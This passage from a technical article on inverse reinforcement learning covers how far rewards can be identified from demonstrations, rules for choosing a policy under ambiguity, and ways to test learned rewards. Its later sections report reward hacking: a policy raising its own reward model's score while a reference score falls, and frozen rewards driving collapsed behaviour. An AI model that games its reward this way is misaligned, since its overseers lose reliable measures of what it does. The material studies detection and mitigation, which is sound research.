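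In one experiment, they gave each method 100 demonstrations from ten random 20-state environments, then measured its worst regret over 1,000 new environments. The original ten were either all about equally different from each other or a mix of similar and unusual ones.

| Method | Equally different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after cycling | 0.029 | 0.136 |
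| Earlier method for designing environments | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Cycling throughout | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the expert's behaviour in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Most of the gain in the first column comes from using several environments instead of one, and choosing among them matters mainly when they differ unevenly. In the last two rows, a reward learned in one environment did worse in new environments than copying the expert, the approach IRL is supposed to improve on.

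The largest saving came on a set of 100 random mazes, where active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that cycling reached with 100. Active choice often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all equally good.

The theory requires the initial cycling phase, but in these experiments the method usually did better without it. So far Villin and colleagues have tested the method only in small environments whose states can be listed, and it must solve a reinforcement learning problem for each environment it has used. The method is suitable when the environment is easy to change and the expert's time is scarce, as when a robotics lab varies the weight or friction of an object.

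### Pooling experts who want different things

Sometimes many experts act in one environment, each with their own reward. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool the experts' data and assume that the log-odds of every expert's choices are combinations of a few shared patterns. If an expert never visits some state, data from experts who do can then provide the missing information. This requires that the experts who visit the state together display all the shared patterns there.

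Tran and colleagues changed which items a simulated recommender system offered, which pushed the simulated users into states they had rarely visited. For every extra 10 percentage points of time spent in such states, the return of two methods that learn from each user separately fell by about 17 points, while the pooled method showed no clear decline. With 128 users or other experts, the pooled method was also 4 to 13 times faster than one of the other two, depending on the environment.

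Pooling solves the problem of missing states, but it doesn't remove shaping. Tran and colleagues remove it by assuming that, in every state, a known weighted average of the rewards for the available actions equals a known number. If we weight the actions equally and set that number to 0 everywhere in the two-button example, the rewards in A and B must be 0, because each has only one action, and Left and Right must give 3.5 and −3.5. This is the canonical form from the section on comparing rewards. An agent that optimizes it correctly presses Left in the original environment but loses 11 after the swap. With the correct averages (1 at Start, 1 in A and 0 in B), the same calculation returns the true reward, but someone has to know those averages in advance.

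### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

A different kind of data can replace a second environment. Skalse and colleagues call two data sources incomparable if each can separate some rewards that the other can't. They prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either one does alone, because two rewards remain indistinguishable only if neither source can separate them.

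They add that most data sources from the same environment leave similar ambiguity. In the two-button example, demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert and comparisons of whole runs both show only that Left is better by 7, so combining them adds no information.

Comparing single steps does help. Bradley–Terry judges prefer a step in A to a step in B 73% of the time, which gives $y = 1$. The demonstrations gave $x + 9y = 7$, so $x = -2$, which matches the result from the swapped environment. With a thousand comparisons, the standard error of $y$ is about 0.07, whereas the swapped expert presses Left only once in 60,000 tries. Comparing a press of Left with a step in A would also determine the bonus at Start.

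The judges must use the same unit of reward as the expert and rate only the step they see. If they judge by regret instead, they will rate the two steps equally, and the learner will again learn the second reward.

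## Choosing and testing a policy when several rewards still fit

Someone who can't collect more data may have to choose a policy while several rewards still fit the existing data. If the same policy is optimal under all of them in the new environment, the choice doesn't depend on which one is true.

Infinitely many rewards may remain, but we can check them all at once:

1. Take a remaining reward that has only one best policy in the new environment, and call that policy $\pi$.
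2. For each state and action, find the largest value of $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ that any remaining reward allows.
3. If none of these numbers is positive, $\pi$ is optimal under every remaining reward.

Each search in step 2 is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. This is because the values of a fixed policy are linear in the reward, and linear equations and inequalities describe the rewards that fit an optimal, Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal demonstrator.

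Suppose a soft-optimal expert with $\alpha = 1$ has shown that Left is better by 7 in the original two-button environment. Let $y$ be the reward for a step in A minus the reward for a step in B. If Left starts to jam 10% of the time and lead to B, it is better by $7 - 0.9y$. Left is therefore still better under every remaining reward with $y$ below about 7.8, so there is no need to choose between those rewards. If someone swaps the buttons' destinations, Left is better by $7 - 18y$. This equals 7 under the second reward, where $y = 0$, and −11 under the true reward, where $y = 1$, so Left is better under the second reward and Right is better under the true one.

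### Rules for choosing between two rewards

Suppose these two rewards are the only candidates, and we don't know which is true. The table gives the regret of four policies after the swap.

| Policy | If the true reward is right | If the second reward is right | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 11 | 0 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Always Right | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Right half the time | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
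| Right with probability 11/18 | 4.28 | 4.28 | 4.28 | 4.28 |

The simplest rule is to optimise whichever reward the learning algorithm returns. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls this a best-case method, because it works if the algorithm happens to return the right reward. If it returns the second reward, the agent presses Left and may lose 11.

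If we weight the rewards equally, always pressing Right has the lower average regret. This rule only works if we can say how likely each reward is. The weights don't have to be exact, since Right has the lower average whenever the true reward gets a weight above 7/18, or about 39%.

Minimax regret needs no weights. It picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here means pressing Right with probability 11/18. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proposes a worst-case rule for reward learning in general and gives an algorithm with guarantees for one kind of problem, deciding which of two policies is better. The rule assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, and a single extreme candidate can determine the result. The resulting regret of 4.28 is also an average over the agent's random choice. An agent that presses a button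 only once will lose 0, 7 or 11. For someone who can't accept that gamble, always pressing Right limits the loss to 7.

A related rule maximises the worst-case return instead of minimising the worst-case regret. In this example, the resulting policy presses each button half the time, which guarantees an expected return of 5.5. But this policy depends on a constant that the data can't determine. Adding 1 to the second reward at every step raises its return for both buttons by 10, and the policy then always presses Right, while subtracting 1 makes it always press Left. The regrets in the table stay the same in both cases, so regret is the safer measure when the zero point of each reward is arbitrary.

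Comparing regret across rewards still requires a common unit. A soft-optimal expert's behaviour determines that unit if we know $\alpha$, but an optimal expert's behaviour doesn't. If we doubled the second reward, it would fit an optimal expert just as well, but the possible regret of Right would rise to 14 and an equal-weight average would then favour Left.

### How limits on the reward decide the answer

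The data allow any value of $y$, not just 0 and 1. Without a limit on $y$, every policy has infinite worst-case regret after the swap, so minimax regret can't choose between them. Lazzati and Metelli give a similar example for an optimal expert. Someone therefore has to limit the rewards, and the choice of limits can determine the policy:

| Assumed range of $y$ | Choice with equal weights | Minimax probability of Right | Worst-case regret |
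|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Right | 61% | 4.3 |
| −1 to 1 | Left | 31% | 7.6 |

The wider range switches the averaging rule to Left, which loses 11 under the true reward, even though the range looks more cautious. Knowing that a step in A is at least as good as a step in B would exclude the negative values.

### Averaging over all remaining rewards

Averaging is easier to compute than minimax regret because it only requires planning with one reward. For any policy $\pi$,

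$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi')\Big] - J_{\bar r}(\pi),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the policy with the lowest average regret is the best policy for $\bar r$. The average of the true reward and the second reward gives 4.5 for Left, 2 for Right, 0.5 for each step in A and 0 in B. After the swap, Left is worth 4.5 and Right is worth 2 + 4.5 = 6.5, so the agent presses Right.

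Lazzati and Metelli extend this to infinitely many rewards with a centroid, the average over a bounded region. They object to the obvious region, all remaining rewards with entries between −1 and 1, because it favours some policies before any data arrive. One of their examples has four deterministic policies, and when the discount factor is close to 1, one of them is optimal for only a sixth of the rewards in that range, rather than a quarter.

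They therefore limit the state values and the differences between action-values instead of the rewards. Each deterministic policy is then optimal for an equal share of the region, at least in the environment where the expert acted. The centroid has a simple formula for each type of expert, apart from changes of scale and added constants:

| Assumed expert | Centroid reward for action $a$ in state $s$ |
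|---|---|
| Optimal | In visited states, 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others. Elsewhere, 1 divided by the number of actions |
| Soft-optimal | $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann-rational | $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ minus the logarithm of the highest action probability in $s$ |

For a soft-optimal expert, the centroid is the log-policy reward from the section on demonstrations. The limits on the unknown value function $v$ are symmetric around 0, so $v$ averages to 0 and drops out. After the swap, Left is still better by 7 under the centroid, and an agent that optimises the centroid loses 11 under the true reward.

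Finding the centroid takes very little data because the formulas don't contain the dynamics. If an optimal expert visits 100 states, each in at least 5% of runs, about 184 runs are enough to find the centroid exactly with 99% confidence. The runs must contain at least as many steps as there are states. Metelli and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of samples to estimate the whole set of feasible rewards in a problem with 100 states.

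Lazzati and Metelli simulated the method on a 10×10 grid. In the new environment, each movement action took the agent in the opposite direction. The agent tried to return to states the expert had visited and repeat the expert's actions there. Its policy closely resembled one designed to match the expert's state-action visits as closely as possible. Repeating the actions makes sense if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if the expert only used them to get somewhere. The simulations compare the method with imitation, so they don't show which of the two is closer to what the expert wanted.

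The centroid can also depend on seemingly irrelevant details of the environment, such as duplicate buttons. If an optimal expert always presses Left, the centroid gives 1 for Left, 0 for Right and 1 for each step in A and B. After the swap, Left is worth 10 and Right 9. Now suppose A and B each have a second button that leads to the same place as the first, and the expert uses only the first one in A. The centroid still gives 1 for that button, but it gives only 0.5 for each button in B, which the expert never visits. After the swap, Left is worth 5.5 and Right 9, so the agent switches to Right.

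### Fixing the reward with a normalisation

Economists usually select one reward by normalisation. In dynamic discrete choice models, their counterpart to IRL, they often set the payoff of doing nothing to zero. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write such conventions in one form:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

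The anchor policy $\mu$ determines which actions to average over, and $g$ fixes their average reward. If $\mu$ always takes one action, $g$ fixes that action's reward. If $\mu$ picks uniformly and $g = 0$, the rewards in each state sum to zero. Tran and colleagues used the same kind of condition to pool experts.

Substituting the formula for the rewards behind a soft-optimal policy gives

$$v(s) = g(s) - \alpha \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu,\, s'}\big[v(s')\big].$$

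This is a Bellman equation for the policy $\mu$, so it has exactly one solution for every $g$. A normalisation therefore always selects one reward. That reward fits the expert perfectly even if the normalisation is false, so no amount of data from the original environment can reveal the mistake.

For example, suppose the anchor actions are Right at Start and the only action in each of A and B, and all three have their rewards set to 0. The expert's behaviour then implies a reward of 7 for Left. After the swap, the agent loses 11, as it did when all the averages in Tran and colleagues' condition were 0.

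Sometimes there is evidence for the anchor. In medicine, historical records may show the average outcome of standard care in each state. Hao and colleagues suggest using standard care as $\mu$ and these averages as $g$. This works if the outcomes measure the same reward that the expert pursued.

### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Choosing a normalisation does not remove the errors caused by finite data. The usual approach first estimates the reward in the original environment, then treats that estimate as exact when planning in the new one. If the first stage doesn't solve its Bellman equation accurately, the remaining error becomes part of the reward used in the second stage.

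Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both environments together. Their coupled estimator in effect corrects the second equation by the leftover error in the first, so a small leftover error no longer has a proportional effect on the new values. This correction does not remove errors in the estimated dynamics.

The regret is at most a constant times the error in the estimated action-values. This bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The constant is larger when the discount factor is close to 1, when the entropy weight is small, or when the data rarely cover what the best policy does.

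This regret is relative to the normalised reward. With the false anchor rewards of 0 and unlimited data, both estimators would learn to press Left after the swap. Their regret under the normalised reward would approach 0, but they would lose about 11 under the true reward. Hao and colleagues say they study what happens after someone chooses a reward to transfer, not how to resolve the ambiguity. The guarantee therefore applies to the true reward only if that reward satisfies the normalisation, or differs from it in a way that doesn't matter in the new environment.

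They tested the method on a sepsis simulator with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations, with "no treatment" as the anchor action. The new environment had different dynamics, discount factor and entropy weight. The table shows results with 2,500 expert episodes and 25,000 episodes from the new environment.

| Entropy weight in the new environment | Regret, two stages | Regret, coupled | Squared error in action-values, two stages | Squared error in action-values, coupled |
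|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 4.06 | 1.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 1.60 | 0.59 |

The coupled estimator predicted values much better but reduced regret by only 1–4%, so it is more useful for forecasting outcomes than for choosing a policy. Another version of the method learned rewards with more than three times the squared error of the two-stage approach, yet its regret was about as low as the coupled estimator's. Reward accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which method gives the better policy.

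### Minimax regret for language models

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply minimax regret to reward models trained on preferences. For each prompt, they assume that the true scores of all possible answers differ from the learned scores $\hat r_i$ by at most $\delta$ in total. (The true scores may vary between users, but only their average matters.) If the model gives answer $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, its worst-case regret is

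$$\delta + \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i\big) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i.$$

In the worst case, the learned score of a single answer is too low by $\delta$. This answer has the highest $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$, so it has a high score but the model rarely gives it.

Suppose two answers have learned scores of 1 and 0, and $\delta = 2$. Minimax regret gives the first answer 75% of the time, for a worst-case regret of 0.75. Maximising the worst-case score gives each answer half the time, which ignores the learned ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned scores rank the answers correctly, even with the wrong gaps, minimax regret does at least as well under the true scores as maximising the worst-case score.

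In training, the method adds a bonus to sampled answers that have high scores but low probability. The learned scores are likely to be more accurate near the model's starting point, so the budget $\delta$ grows as the model moves away from it. The trained model had 0.5 billion parameters, and a separate reward model that was never used to update the policy judged it. The best improvement during training was 1.43 for the main version of the method, 1.27 for the standard method GRPO and 0.79 for worst-case score. A simpler version of the method reached only 1.17, so the details of the bonus and the budget matter. The method also uses a stronger reward model, which many developers won't have, to set the initial budget and tune the training.

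The method protects only against errors within the budget. If a bad answer mistakenly scores 5 more than every other answer and $\delta$ is below 5, the minimax policy always gives the bad answer. The budget is also centered on a single learned reward, so it doesn't cover every reward that fits the comparisons. In a conversation with several turns, a large offset on a later prompt fits the data perfectly but can lie far outside the budget.

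### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward

Whichever rule someone uses, they should test the reward before relying on it. Many methods train a policy while they are still learning the reward, so that policy's good behaviour doesn't show that the final reward can train another policy to behave well. A simple test is to freeze the reward, use it to train a new policy from scratch and have someone judge the new policy's behaviour.

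McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran this test on rewards learned from simulated preferences. One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They trained the original policy for 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training improved the original policy, but fresh policies trained on the resulting rewards did worse. With 8 million steps, the comparisons mostly involved good runs. They suspect that the reward models therefore learned little about the clumsy behaviour a fresh policy starts with.

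A second task had an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. The original policies rarely went outside, so the data hardly constrained the reward there, and some reward networks gave it high values by accident. With a single reward network, some fresh policies earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original one. Averaging helps because the accidental high values differ from network to network. McKinney and colleagues caution that both tasks were simple and that the remedies may not work at a larger scale.

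A test should also last at least as long as the planned training, with checks along the way, because further training can raise a policy's rating from its own reward model while lowering its rating from another. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a language model's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between training steps 320 and 460, while its rating from a separate reference model fell from 803 to 502.

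Testing should also include several runs. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a frozen reward model that caused severe failure in only one run. In that run, the model predicted a return far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed, but the average over all runs barely changed. If one run in twenty fails like this, a test of five runs will miss the failure 77% of the time. The worst run is worth checking as well as the average, and an impossibly high predicted return is worth treating as a warning even when the true return can't be measured.

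Passing this test shows that the reward can produce good behaviour in that environment, with that algorithm and amount of training. The test can't distinguish between rewards that have the same best policy. In the original two-button environment, the second reward would pass every time.

### Changing the environment on purpose

The tester has to change the dynamics or the discount factor to detect that kind of error. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives two reasons to vary the discount factor and the length of episodes. If people compare single steps by their reward, their answers contain no information about the discount factor. And preferences between fragments of equal length can't reveal whether a constant was added to every reward, though such a constant matters when episodes can end early.

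The test changes should resemble those the agent will encounter, and at least some should change which policy is optimal. The second reward passes when Left jams 10% of the time but fails after the swap or at a discount factor of 0.5. The state-only reward from the previous section passes the swap but also fails at 0.5. Checking that the recommended policy stays the same is not enough. Left is optimal under the second reward in all three environments, so that reward fails in the two where Left is no longer the right choice.

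Inspecting the learned reward can suggest which changes to the test environment to try. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined a reward learned from an expert in a small grid world. Its outputs differed significantly from those of the true reward, but policies trained on the two rewards earned almost the same return in both test environments. But the learned reward would have drawn the agent to an object that destroyed the goal. Neither test environment could reveal this, though someone who understood the learned reward could build an environment that would.

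A passing test result applies only to the environments tested and, if the reward has no sharp thresholds, perhaps to some between them. Without limits on the reward's size, even a small further change to the environment could reverse which policy is best.

### Comparing policies from rival rewards

Another test is to train policies on several rewards that fit the data equally well and compare how they behave. If two policies differ in a way that matters, at least one of the rewards is unsafe to use in that situation, and we can tell this without knowing the true reward.

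Average scores can hide such differences, so it helps to count specific failures. In *CriticHack* (2026), robot policies trained on a learned visual reward called Robometer acted on the wrong object about 5 percentage points more often than policies trained on a reward for task completion. The same kind of count would work for rewards that fit the same data equally well, though these two weren't chosen to do so.

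Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained in the same way may resolve the ambiguity in the same way. For instance, five networks that all learn something close to the log-policy reward will all make Left the best action after the swap. A better test is to construct rival rewards deliberately, by adding different potentials or choosing different normalisations, and to search for the one that disagrees most while still fitting the data. If the search covers every reward that might be true and finds no disagreement, the choice between them doesn't matter in that environment.

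If training many policies would take too much compute, one can instead compare how the rewards rank a large set of recorded runs. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares a learned reward with a known one this way, and argues that the method accounts for all the runs, not just the best ones. But recorded runs may not include the unusual behaviour that an optimiser would find. A STARC distance covers all policies in an environment, but is difficult to estimate in large environments.

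Once two policies disagree, the next step is to find where they first act differently and show someone what follows from each action. After the swap, a judge could compare a run that starts with Left with one that starts with Right. Under the true reward, a Bradley–Terry judge would choose the run with Left only about once in 60,000 comparisons, but under the second reward the judge would choose it 99.9% of the time, so a single answer would almost settle which of the two rewards is right. If nobody can judge the runs, an expert could instead demonstrate what to do in the disputed environment, and the active method of Villin and colleagues helps choose where to ask for a demonstration.

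Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, turn this kind of inspection into a training loop. The method starts with a hand-written reward and trains a policy on it. People then compare that policy's runs with runs from a trusted reference policy. Where the reward ranks two runs wrongly, the method favors lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's, because many hand-written rewards fail by scoring undesirable behavior too highly. It then trains a new policy and repeats. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this took far fewer comparisons to reach good performance than learning a reward from scratch. The preferences in these tests came from a simulated Bradley–Terry judge, so the result doesn't show how well the loop would work with people who make other kinds of mistakes.
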